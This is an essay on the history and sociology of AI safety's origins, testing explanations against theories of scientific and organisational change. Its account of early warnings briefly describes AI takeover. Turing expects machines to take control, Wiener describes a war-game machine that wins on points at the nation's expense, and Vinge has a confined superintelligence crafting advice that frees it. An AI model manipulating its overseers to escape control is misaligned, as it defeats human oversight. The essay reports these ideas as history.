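# Why AI safety began partly outside mainstream AI research, and why research institutions are hard to redirect

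## The question, and what would count as an answer

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In its early years it dealt mainly with machines that nobody had yet built, which would be more capable than people at most intellectual work. The worry behind it is about as old as the computer. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, warned that if a machine acts too fast to interrupt, its makers should make sure it has the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until human intelligence is far behind.

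No research field followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), found it astonishing that the founders of AI research mostly gave no thought to risk, even though they believed human-level machines were close. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first organisation devoted to the subject, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000, thirty-five years after Good's paper (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). He was twenty and came from outside academic AI, with no university post. Why did it happen that way, and could it have gone otherwise? The answer bears on how hard it is to redirect an established field, that is, to move it toward a goal it did not already pursue.

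### What counts as AI safety

Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers or users intend, or in line with human values. Burden et al. point out that the values may belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system can be well aligned with its owner and still harm everyone else. Alignment is therefore only part of safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Much early work on alignment was concerned with this kind of risk.

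People disagree about what "AI safety" covers, and this affects how puzzling the field's origins are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the term should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and privacy. They also show that people in the field often use it more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) places the field within a much older tradition of research on the safety of technologies and industrial systems, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces its roots to technology ethics and safety engineering, with a formal start only in the mid-2010s. Many people in those traditions were professors, so under the broad usage the puzzle about origins largely goes away. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead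 starts the field's history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

A definition of "AI safety" can also be too narrow. If it covers only what Yudkowsky's circle worked on, then outsiders founded the field by definition and there is nothing left to explain. It seems better to define the field by its question, which is how people can keep machines more capable than themselves from doing very serious harm. Anyone who worked on that question counts, whatever their employer and whatever they called the work. By this definition, Wiener and Good were early contributors, and both held research posts.

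### How mainstream AI research works

Mainstream AI research is the work that universities and company laboratories publish at the main AI conferences. Most of it today is machine learning, which builds systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences. The best known are NeurIPS and ICML, for machine learning, and the meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A researcher submits a paper, a few other researchers review it, and accepted papers count toward jobs, promotion and grants. Many researchers also post their papers online before or instead of formal review.

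In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Conitzer, an AI professor at Duke University, described most conference research as technical progress, such as a better algorithm for a problem the field already recognises. Researchers think that is where they can be useful and win their peers' respect, whether or not they find the philosophical questions important. Work on a topic without recognised problems is hard to get accepted, because there are no standard tests on which to show an improvement and few referees who could tell good work from bad. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety still had no independent conference, though workshops and panels on it had become regular at the large ones.

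Companies now hold much of the power that universities once had. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department can match. This matters less for the puzzle about 2000. A scientist with an ordinary academic job could have taken up AI safety then with little more than time and a few students, so a lack of computing power cannot be what stopped them.

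### Did, likely to, had to

Someone who says that AI safety began outside the mainstream may mean only that this happened. They may also mean that it was likely, given how research institutions work, or that it had to happen that way because no insider could have started the field.

A toy model can distinguish these claims. Suppose that insiders start lasting research efforts on the problem at an average rate of *a* per year, and outsiders at a rate of *b*. If the rates are constant and the two groups act independently, the chance that an outsider starts first is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The bare historical claim is that an outsider did start first. "Likely to" means that *b* is much larger than *a*, and "had to" means that *a* is practically zero.

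Suppose *b* is twice *a*. Outsiders would then come first two times in three, whereas if *a* is zero they always would. Seeing outsiders come first once therefore favours "had to" over this milder view by odds of only three to two. The lack of such efforts before 2000 adds limited evidence. If insiders started them once in ten years on average, the chance of none in thirty-five years would be about 3%, but if they started them once in fifty years, it would be about 50%. The lack of earlier efforts is good evidence that the AI community was not eager to take up the subject, but poor evidence that it would never have done so. Outsiders founded nothing in those years either, which is hard to explain if academic institutions alone were to blame.

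The model is crude, because both rates probably rose as computers improved and the internet let scattered people find each other, and because an outsider's success changes what insiders do next. Still, it shows why the founding itself can't establish much beyond the weakest claim.

The right evidence for that weakest claim is a dated record of who worked on the question, who paid them and where they published. Counts of papers are a poor substitute. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity from 2015, which dates the field's growth but is little evidence of who started it. Testimony from insiders is more useful. Conitzer wrote that people outside the core AI research community had raised most of the concerns about superintelligence. Bart Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that when he and Eric Horvitz chaired an AAAI study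 of long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, the warnings came from outside AI and the general feeling was that they were too alarmist. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the study's members as leading AI researchers. Neither Conitzer nor Selman had an obvious motive to give outsiders too much credit.

But the claim needs the word "partly", because academics also helped establish AI safety. An outsider here means someone without a position, publication record or reputation in the field they try to change. Yudkowsky had none of these. Bostrom, who founded an institute at Oxford in 2005, was an outsider to AI but not to academia. Roman Yampolskiy was a computer scientist with a university post. According to his own paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he coined the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2010 and presented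 the idea at a peer-reviewed conference a year later. Transformer also credits a handful of established academics with bringing the subject to machine-learning researchers, among them Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre for it at Berkeley in 2016.

Showing that AI safety was likely to begin outside mainstream AI research requires evidence from other cases. We need to know how often new fields begin outside established ones, how often successful scientists move to a distant topic, and what they lose by moving. Without these comparisons, a single striking case can be mistaken for a general rule. Game theory, by contrast, was started by two very well-established scholars, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

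Showing that AI safety "had to" begin outside the field takes far more evidence. Every plausible route from the inside must have been closed, and even one attempt from inside that nearly succeeded would count against the claim. Two facts make it look doubtful. First, insiders could evidently publish the worry. Wiener did so in *Science* as a professor at MIT, and Good held research positions at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when his 1965 paper came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Second, unpopular ideas could survive inside the field. Conitzer notes that most AI researchers had dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI, until the few who stuck with it began to get impressive results. The comparison is imperfect because neural-network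 researchers could run experiments and publish small successes along the way. Publishing a warning is also much easier than founding a field, which takes salaries, students and a supply of problems to work on.

### Four rival explanations

**Insiders had a lot to lose by switching.** A researcher who drops a productive line of work gives up accumulated skill, a steady flow of papers, and perhaps the grants that pay their students. On this account, many insiders may have found the worry reasonable but had no way to act on it. We would then expect people with secure jobs to move first and others to follow once funding was available. Conitzer's career offers a small test. He accepted a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received $10 million from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. The money did draw in an established researcher. But the losses from switching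 do not seem enough to explain why the grant went to work on how AI systems might make ethical decisions, or why Conitzer wrote that AI researchers did not yet see how to address superintelligence usefully.

**The early arguments were too speculative to support a research programme.** If this is correct, mainstream researchers behaved sensibly. The explanation deserves to be taken seriously, partly because people sympathetic to AI safety accept much of it. Burden et al. call the twentieth-century ideas purely speculative and consider scepticism toward them perfectly reasonable, given the lack of a formal framework or observations. When Bostrom spoke at the AAAI conference in 2016, the association's president, Tom Dietterich, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. His question was practical as well as sceptical, because a supervisor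 with no experiment to suggest has little to offer a student. Bostrom had argued that the prospect deserved the utmost seriousness even if its probability was moderately small. Both could be right, since the stakes can be high enough to justify attention even when there is no tractable work to do.

This explanation predicts that insiders would arrive once somebody turned the worry into workable problems, or once AI systems made it less remote. There is some support for each. *Mind the Gap!* credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems. Selman saw opinion shift among a good fraction of AI researchers about five years after the AAAI study, and attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. The explanation doesn't account for why so few people with the right training tried to make the arguments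 less speculative. Perhaps nobody could have done better in 1990, or perhaps nobody skilled enough tried.

**Insiders excluded the topic to protect their field's standing.** Sociologists use the term boundary work for what scientists say and do to mark some people or claims as outside real science. AI researchers had reasons to do a lot of it, because their field had twice promised too much and then lost funding and reputation in an "AI winter". By the late 1980s, Bostrom writes, "AI" had become an unwanted label even among academics. Conitzer thought the experience had taught researchers to avoid anything that looked like hype. After Bostrom's 2016 talk, some of them complained online that giving him such a forum conferred undeserved credibility, an objection that would apply however good the talk was.

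Exclusion is hard to tell apart from honest doubt, because the same remark can express either. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh from the 2016 audience by observing that Bostrom's talk contained no data, then granted that the nature of the problem made this unavoidable. His remark could have been a scientific objection or a way of excluding Bostrom. It would help to know whether researchers treated the same idea differently when an insider proposed it under another name, and whether they also demanded data for hopeful forecasts. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, discussed superintelligence alongside HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. Associating an idea with fiction can be a fair comment on the evidence for it, or a way to avoid examining that evidence.

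**It was an accident.** When only a few people care about a problem, a great deal depends on who they are. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, wrote an influential essay on the subject in 1993 but did not organise research on it. Yudkowsky did, through the Singularity Institute, but Burden et al. report that the institute first set out to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the safety problems such a system would raise. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

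How the founders behaved may have mattered as much as who they were. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics' wariness resembled what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. A founder who wrote conventional papers and attended the usual conferences might have met less of it. An explanation based on chance fits almost any outcome, so it can be tested only by comparison with other fields. If fields with similar incentives and similarly thin early arguments began inside mainstream research about as often as outside it, chance would be a large part of the explanation.

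The four explanations can all be true at once, and they reinforce one another. Exclusion makes switching harder, and weak arguments make exclusion easy to justify. The important question is which of them, if removed, would have changed the outcome, and the timing of events makes that hard to judge. Between 2014 and 2016, Bostrom's book drew public attention, Musk provided funding, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and deep learning produced some of its most striking results. Insiders began to take up AI safety in larger numbers at about the same time, as we would expect under nearly every one of these explanations.

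## What theories of science and organisations predict

Historians and sociologists have several general theories of why research communities and organisations resist change. They developed these theories from other cases, such as Victorian physics and the growth of bureaucracies, so nobody tailored them to AI safety. But almost any theory of resistance will "predict" that AI researchers resisted. A theory can help choose between the four explanations only if it implies something more specific that the evidence could contradict.

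### Which questions count

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave the most familiar account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a research community accepts an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, as a model of good work. Kuhn called such a model, together with its assumptions and methods, a paradigm. Students learn by solving textbook problems based on the paradigm, and later, as researchers, they extend it to new cases. Kuhn called this work normal science. Researchers doing it look for puzzles, his term for problems that the paradigm gives them reason to think have a solution, with agreed rules for recognising one.

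Kuhn's definition of a puzzle does not require the problem to be important. He said that curing cancer and designing a lasting peace often don't qualify, because they may have no solution. Researchers tend to set such problems aside as metaphysics, another discipline's business, or too messy to be worth the time. Kuhn thought this narrowness was productive because people who agree on fundamentals can study small questions in depth, and they know what results to expect, so they notice when one is different.

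Conitzer describes conference research as finding better solutions to problems the field already recognises, which resembles Kuhn's account of normal science. The question of how to control a machine more capable than people was more like Kuhn's example of designing a lasting peace. In 2000 it had no worked example, and nobody could have said what a solution would look like.

If Kuhn is right, researchers should take up AI safety one part at a time, starting with the parts that have been turned into puzzles, and the order should depend more on how tractable the problems are than on how dangerous they are. In machine learning, a puzzle usually comes with a benchmark, a standard test for scoring and comparing AI systems, so safety problems with benchmarks should attract researchers first. It would count against Kuhn if many researchers entered the field before it had any such problems, or if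 well-specified problems lay untouched for years.

Kuhn's better-known theory of scientific revolutions fits less well. In a revolution, failures that the paradigm can't absorb pile up until someone, usually young or new to the field, proposes a replacement. Yudkowsky was both young and new to the field, but he was asking what would happen if AI research succeeded, not pointing to its failures. Researchers can work for decades without getting a result that makes them consider that question. Whether AI had a paradigm in 2000 is also debatable. Researchers disagreed about whether to build on logical rules, statistics or neural networks, and a field that divided should have had some room for a strange new question. Perhaps it didn't because the rival schools still agreed that a result meant a program that did something better than the last one.

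### Drawing the line around science

In Kuhn's account, researchers ignore a question because they can't do anything with it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described how scientists actively exclude rivals through boundary work. They choose certain characteristics, attribute them to science in general, and use them to portray a rival as unscientific. They do this mostly in front of the public and politicians, and they stand to gain authority, money or freedom from interference.

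The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, described science differently depending on which rival he was arguing against. He argued against the Church that science was useful and checked its theories against observed facts. When his rivals were engineers, whom many Britons credited with the steam engine and the telegraph, he argued that science was theoretical, looked for the principles behind the facts, and needed no practical application to justify it. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science really is both practical and pure.

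A second case comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, where anatomists shut out the phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologists' leader, George Combe, failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, a test that a new idea can pass only if insiders have already accepted it. But Hamilton also ran experiments that apparently contradicted Combe's claims about the cerebellum. Combe still defended phrenology, as an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a fellow scientist. Scientists can evidently have good reasons to reject an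 idea even while they exclude its supporters. Phrenology was wrong, so boundary work against an idea is not evidence that the idea is right.

Tyndall's inconsistency shows why it matters whether AI researchers hold colleagues' hopeful forecasts to the same standards as outsiders' warnings. If the standards differ, that would point to boundary work. As in Edinburgh, the field might accept some of the outsiders' ideas without admitting the people who first proposed them.

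People do boundary work against rivals who threaten something they have. Few AI researchers had much to fear from a tiny non-profit in 2000, and before that there was hardly anyone to exclude. Gieryn's mechanism therefore can't explain most of the early silence, unless researchers feared that the public would remember their own field's broken promises. It predicts the sharpest exclusion after 2014, when Bostrom's book and Musk's money had made the outsiders competitors for attention.

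Scientists can also use boundaries to avoid blame. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open research was helping the Soviet military. It separated basic research at universities from its technological uses, attributed the leaks mainly to equipment sales and espionage, and recommended leaving scientific communication almost entirely free. But the same panel stressed how much American technology owed to basic research when it discussed funding. An AI researcher would be drawing the same boundary if they cited an algorithm's uses in a grant application but treated harm from those uses as somebody else's responsibility.

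### How a new question gets in

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new fields and schools of thought as something like political movements. They define a movement as an organised, collective effort to carry out a programme of intellectual change that others in the same domain find contentious. It is political because success would shift jobs, attention and money from some people to others.

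"A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" offers four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and when they have places, such as departments or conferences, to stay in contact with possible recruits. Its success also depends on whether they describe the new ideas in terms that match what people in the field already care about.

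In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel about the theory on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The institute was itself an outsider and was evidently studying how outsiders gain acceptance. Frickel said that good ideas are necessary, but the ones that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. He considered the belief that the best new ideas drive science largely mistaken.

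The first proposition fits the beginnings of AI safety poorly. Eminence should help, since a famous professor can annoy colleagues at little risk and knows where to find money, while a junior researcher who changes direction runs risks that large-scale studies have since measured. But Yudkowsky had no standing in AI, and Bostrom's was in philosophy. Wiener and Good had standing and were worried, but neither started a movement. The later growth of the field fits much better. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, criticised the field's central aim of building machines that pursue whatever objective people give them.

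The proposition concerns likelihood, so one exception doesn't refute it, and one success wouldn't confirm it either. A defender of the theory could also date the movement from about 2014, when people began trying in earnest to change machine learning itself. This seems reasonable, because Frickel and Gross define a movement by its conflict with the norms of a particular intellectual domain, and Yudkowsky was hardly in machine learning. But if the movement is dated from the arrival of eminent people, their arrival can't count as a successful prediction of the theory.

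The order of events inside machine learning is a fairer test of the proposition. Safety work there should have stayed marginal until senior insiders objected in public, then grown fastest where those insiders could recruit. If students and newcomers with outside funding instead built up the work first, and senior researchers endorsed it afterwards, the proposition fails even for the later period.

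*New academic fields as social movements* (2005) adds that to win over the academic establishment, people building a new field need persuasive arguments but must also keep to the norms, styles and standards of neighbouring fields. It illustrates this model with four histories, including that of AI, which was itself once a new field without recognition. On this view, Yudkowsky would have lost support by publishing mostly online, without peer review, even among people who might have found his arguments convincing.

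All of this rests on limited evidence. Frickel and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies reveal little about the wider forces that produce movements. He wanted explicit comparisons, and young fields such as nanotechnology and bioethics are obvious candidates.

### Why organisations stay as they are, or change together

Universities, companies and conferences can resist change for reasons that have little to do with what any one researcher believes. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argue that selection produces structural inertia, the tendency of established organisations to change more slowly than their surroundings. Customers, funders and recruits prefer organisations that deliver much the same quality every time and can account for how they spent their resources.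 To do this, an organisation has to reproduce its own structure from day to day, with fixed routines, settled goals and clear lines of authority, which also make it hard to change. Competition doesn't remove this rigidity, because organisations without these features fail more often and the survivors are mostly rigid.

Hannan and Freeman argue that inertia is strongest in an organisation's core, which includes its stated mission, form of authority and basic technology. An old organisation that changes its core loses the reliability it has built up and becomes nearly as fragile as a new one. Hannan concludes on his Stanford web page that inertia makes selection a main source of change across a population of organisations, which means that change comes more from new organisations replacing old ones than from old ones reforming.

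If the theory is right, most organisations with AI safety as their central purpose should be new. Older organisations should make minor additions, such as a safety workshop or committee, but keep their existing criteria for hiring people and accepting papers. An established laboratory or conference that reorganised around safety as its central purpose and prospered would be evidence against the theory.

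Structural inertia theory applies only loosely to individual professors and is a better guide to companies and conferences. A university can let a professor change topic, or open a new institute, without changing anything its survival depends on. Oxford opened an institute for Bostrom in 2005, which could be seen as an old organisation adapting or a new one starting up. It seems fairest to define the organisation as the unit that hires the researchers and sets their agenda, which makes the institute new, but this choice favours the theory and a critic could reject it. The theory also implies that organisations founded to make AI safe should themselves become harder to redirect as they acquire customers and routines.

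DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, describe three processes that make organisations of the same kind so alike. In the coercive process, governments or funders make similar demands of all the organisations they have power over. In the mimetic process, managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that appears successful. In the normative process, members of a profession, who share the same training, carry the same idea of proper work from one employer to the next. As a result, managers who are each trying to change their own organisation make it more like the others.

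The pressure to conform should be greatest where resources come from few sources, goals are vague, the technology is uncertain and the staff are highly professional. Academic AI in 2000 seems to fit this description. "Intelligence" was a vague goal, nobody knew which methods would work, and in the United States a few doctoral programmes and military research agencies supplied much of the talent and money. Academia in general may have the same problem. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell and DiMaggio now lament that it has calcified.

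These pressures can also spread a topic to every department after keeping it out. A department that hires for AI safety looks odd while no leading department works on it, but once several prestigious ones do, departments without it start to stand out. We should therefore see adoption stay rare for a long time and then rise quickly, with late adopters copying whatever arrangements the leaders happened to choose. Lasting variety among similar departments or companies would count against the theory. Copying can also be superficial. Powell (2023), in a presentation on the theory, listed symbolic conformity among the effects of institutional pressure, so a company might imitate a rival's safety team without changing its own decisions about training and releasing models.

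Hannan and Freeman expect change to come from new organisations, while DiMaggio and Powell expect existing organisations to change in step with one another. If the big universities and companies took up AI safety seriously within a few years of each other, inertia was weaker than Hannan and Freeman supposed.

### The case for resistance

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought science needed resistance to new ideas, which these accounts can make look like a defect. He thought so although he had more reason than most to resent it. During the First World War he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid. In his theory, the surface attracts molecules from some distance, with a force that doesn't depend on temperature, so the gas can build up in a thick layer. Leading scientists, including Einstein and Fritz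 Haber, rejected this because the physics of the day seemed to rule out such a force. Irving Langmuir's rival theory, in which the layer is one molecule thick, prevailed. From about 1930, physicists used quantum mechanics to show that forces of the kind Polanyi needed exist.

In a 1963 essay in *Science*, Polanyi argued that his critics had nevertheless been entitled to reject the theory. Scientists can't investigate every claim that contradicts what they believe. Most such claims are wrong, and journals that published them all would fill up with nonsense. Researchers therefore have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is faulty, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. In a passage reprinted in Jones's *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi calls the authority of scientific opinion indispensable and its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He objected to people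 such as Bertrand Russell, who wrote as if science had replaced authority with observation. He wanted scientists to admit that they had an orthodoxy and that dissent from it was risky.

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, observed that scientists judge work partly by its plausibility, which favours conformity, and partly by its originality, which favours dissent. He did not think that orthodoxy should suppress originality, but he knew that the balance could go wrong for a long time. Mars Hill Audio recounts his example of Planck's quantum theory, which took eleven years to win final acceptance.

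AI researchers in 2000 had a stronger case for dismissing Yudkowsky than scientists had for dismissing Polanyi. Polanyi had a doctorate, measurements that supported his theory, and other successful work to sustain his career, while the founders of AI safety had an argument about machines that did not exist. If scientists were entitled to dismiss Polanyi, AI researchers seem to have been entitled to dismiss Yudkowsky.

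But Polanyi's defence depends on errors being correctable. The mistake about adsorption set science back some years and somewhat damaged his reputation before other people corrected it. If scientists mistakenly rejected a warning about human extinction, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

A deviant claim is worth studying early when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is right, *L* is the harm if it is right and the field ignores it, *q* is the share of that harm that early study would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the study. Suppose that *c* is 1 and *p* is one in a hundred. If *L* is 50, even a study that would prevent all the harm is worth only half its cost, and Polanyi's critics would have been right to ignore him. If *L* is 10,000, the same study is worth a hundred times its cost. But if people in 2000 knew so little that early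 work would have prevented only a hundredth of that harm, the expected benefit falls to 1 and the study only breaks even.

A sceptic can therefore accept that the stakes are high and still hold that work in 2000 was premature. It would also be unwise to allocate attention in proportion to claimed stakes, since anybody can claim a larger catastrophe. But *c* can be quite small. A field with thousands of researchers could have paid five of them to study the question for a few years without believing any of the claims about the risk.

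Research communities are badly equipped to investigate claims they don't yet find credible, because the publications, academic posts and grants that mark a claim as credible are also what people need to investigate it. Polanyi gives a good argument for being strict about which claims to accept, but it is a much weaker argument for being strict about which to investigate when a wrong rejection can't be undone. A field that can't separate these decisions will tend to leave the investigation to outsiders with their own money.

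If AI researchers' caution was the kind that Polanyi defended, those who doubted the warnings should have started to change their minds when AI systems began to behave as the warnings described, no matter who reported it. If their doubts stayed the same despite this evidence, or disappeared when only the funding had changed, the doubts would need another explanation.

### What to look for

Several of these predictions could hold at once. They differ most over who moves first and what makes them move.

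| Theory | What should happen in AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn on normal science | Researchers take up the most tractable safety problems first, especially those with benchmarks | Many researchers enter before such problems exist, or ignore them for years afterwards |
| Gieryn on boundary work | Researchers ask more evidence of outsiders' warnings than of colleagues' hopes, above all once the outsiders have money and attention | Researchers hold both to the same standard throughout |
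| Frickel and Gross on movements | Safety work in machine learning grows after senior insiders complain in public | Students and newcomers build it up first |
| Hannan and Freeman on inertia | New organisations make safety their core purpose, and old ones add it at the edges | Old organisations rebuild their core around safety and prosper |
| DiMaggio and Powell on similarity | After long neglect, most organisations adopt safety work at about the same time and in similar forms | Similar organisations go on treating it very differently |
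| Polanyi on orthodoxy | Scepticism weakens as evidence of danger appears | Scepticism ignores the evidence, or follows the funding |

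## The historical record of the founding, 1950 to 2012

Frickel and Gross proposed that eminent people are the most likely to start an intellectual movement. If they are right, AI safety should have begun long before 2000, since the best-known early warnings came from four established scientists. Their texts show what each expected to happen and how little they asked other researchers to do about it.

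### Four warnings

Alan Turing gave his warning in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, where he worked at the university. Each week a panel discussed a guest's talk, and one of the regular panellists was Michael Polanyi, who later defended scientists' right to ignore implausible claims. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which Burden et al. quote, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he defended conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research. He proposed no line of research to go with his conjecture that machines would take control, and he died three years after the broadcast.

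Norbert Wiener had a better platform, a lecture at the December 1959 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that became a paper in *Science*. He wanted to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat its programmer. The speed of such a machine worried him more because it could also surprise its makers.

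Wiener applied this to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. Researchers today would recognise this as an alignment problem. Wiener compared it to slavery, because an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience.

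But Wiener called it a moral problem, and he asked scientists to use their imagination to foresee where the new machines might lead. He said they would find this hard because science develops so slowly compared with a human life that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can't easily judge whether it serves human ends. He suggested no method or experiment. The people who later took up the question may not have known his paper well. In a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, Jonah Sinick said he was struck by how much the paper overlapped with the forum's own discussions.

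I. J. Good took the idea directly to AI researchers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) drew on talks he had given in 1962 and 1963, one of them in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering conference. Good wanted such a machine built early, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that the value might be negative.

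Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. His warning about control takes up half a sentence, and he leaves that condition out when he repeats the claim in his conclusions. Most of the paper is about how a brain or an artificial neural network might store memories and meanings, so a young researcher inspired by it would have gone to work on neural networks.

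Vernor Vinge, of the Department of Mathematical Sciences at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called its creation the Singularity because he expected existing ways of understanding the world to fail afterwards. He considered human extinction one possible result. He thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but hadn't pursued its most disturbing consequences.

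Vinge also asked what could be done, and his answers were discouraging:

- **Confinement.** People might lock the machine up and use only its advice. But if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time in which to devise advice that happened to set it free.
- **Built-in rules.** Rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind.
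- **A ban.** The military and economic advantages of automation were so large that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

Vinge did propose a research programme, parts of which he said ordinary computer science departments could carry out. It was on intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable, for example by letting teams of humans and programs enter chess tournaments. He had hoped that this would be a clearly safer route to superhuman intelligence, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. A computer scientist persuaded by Vinge in 1993 would have been right to be frightened but had little reason to think that work on controlling AI would succeed.

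*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists a 1979 book based on interviews in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin warned that it would be difficult to match the goals of very intelligent machines to those of people. In 1987, AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed an article by Mitchell Waldrop calling for a theory and practice of "machine ethics". AI researchers could therefore have read about the problem in their own association's magazine thirteen years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

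No research programme followed, apparently because none of the four authors proposed a problem about control that a graduate student could work on. They stopped there for different reasons. Good wanted the machine built, Vinge doubted that anyone could control it, and Wiener thought the problem was a matter of conscience. Nothing in the papers suggests that they feared for their careers. Good said he offered no apology for speculating, since any new endeavour needs the most speculation at the start.

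### An institute founded to build AI

Yudkowsky's path to the subject began among enthusiasts for advanced technology. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in 2000 he was mostly self-educated and had been active among the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. He published his ideas on mailing lists. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he released "The Singularitarian Principles" in January 2000 and a new version of a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in May. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it.

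MIRI, as the institute is now called, says its original goal was to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. Sources differ on when that changed. MIRI says Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, while Wikipedia says the institute began to focus on risk in 2005. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax returns until 2006 gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly" Yudkowsky meant an AI whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. These accounts are compatible if within a few years he came to see safety as the main difficulty but still hoped to build the machine himself. An organisation's stated mission can also lag behind its founder's opinions.

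Yudkowsky shared the AI pioneers' ambition to build an intelligent machine and thought that success might come soon. He worried about controlling such a machine because he was planning to build one. This sequence casts doubt on the idea that AI safety was founded by a critic of AI research who failed to get a hearing and set up on his own. Control seemed less urgent to a researcher in 2000 who did not expect such a machine in their lifetime. Expecting success was not enough to make someone worry, though, since the founders of AI had also expected it and mostly ignored the risk.

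Because Yudkowsky had no academic position, he could write at length on one subject without approval from a supervisor or referee. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which proposed a machine whose main goal would be to become friendlier and which would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned. Burden et al. also describe a later proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he left basic questions open, such as how much agreement would be enough.

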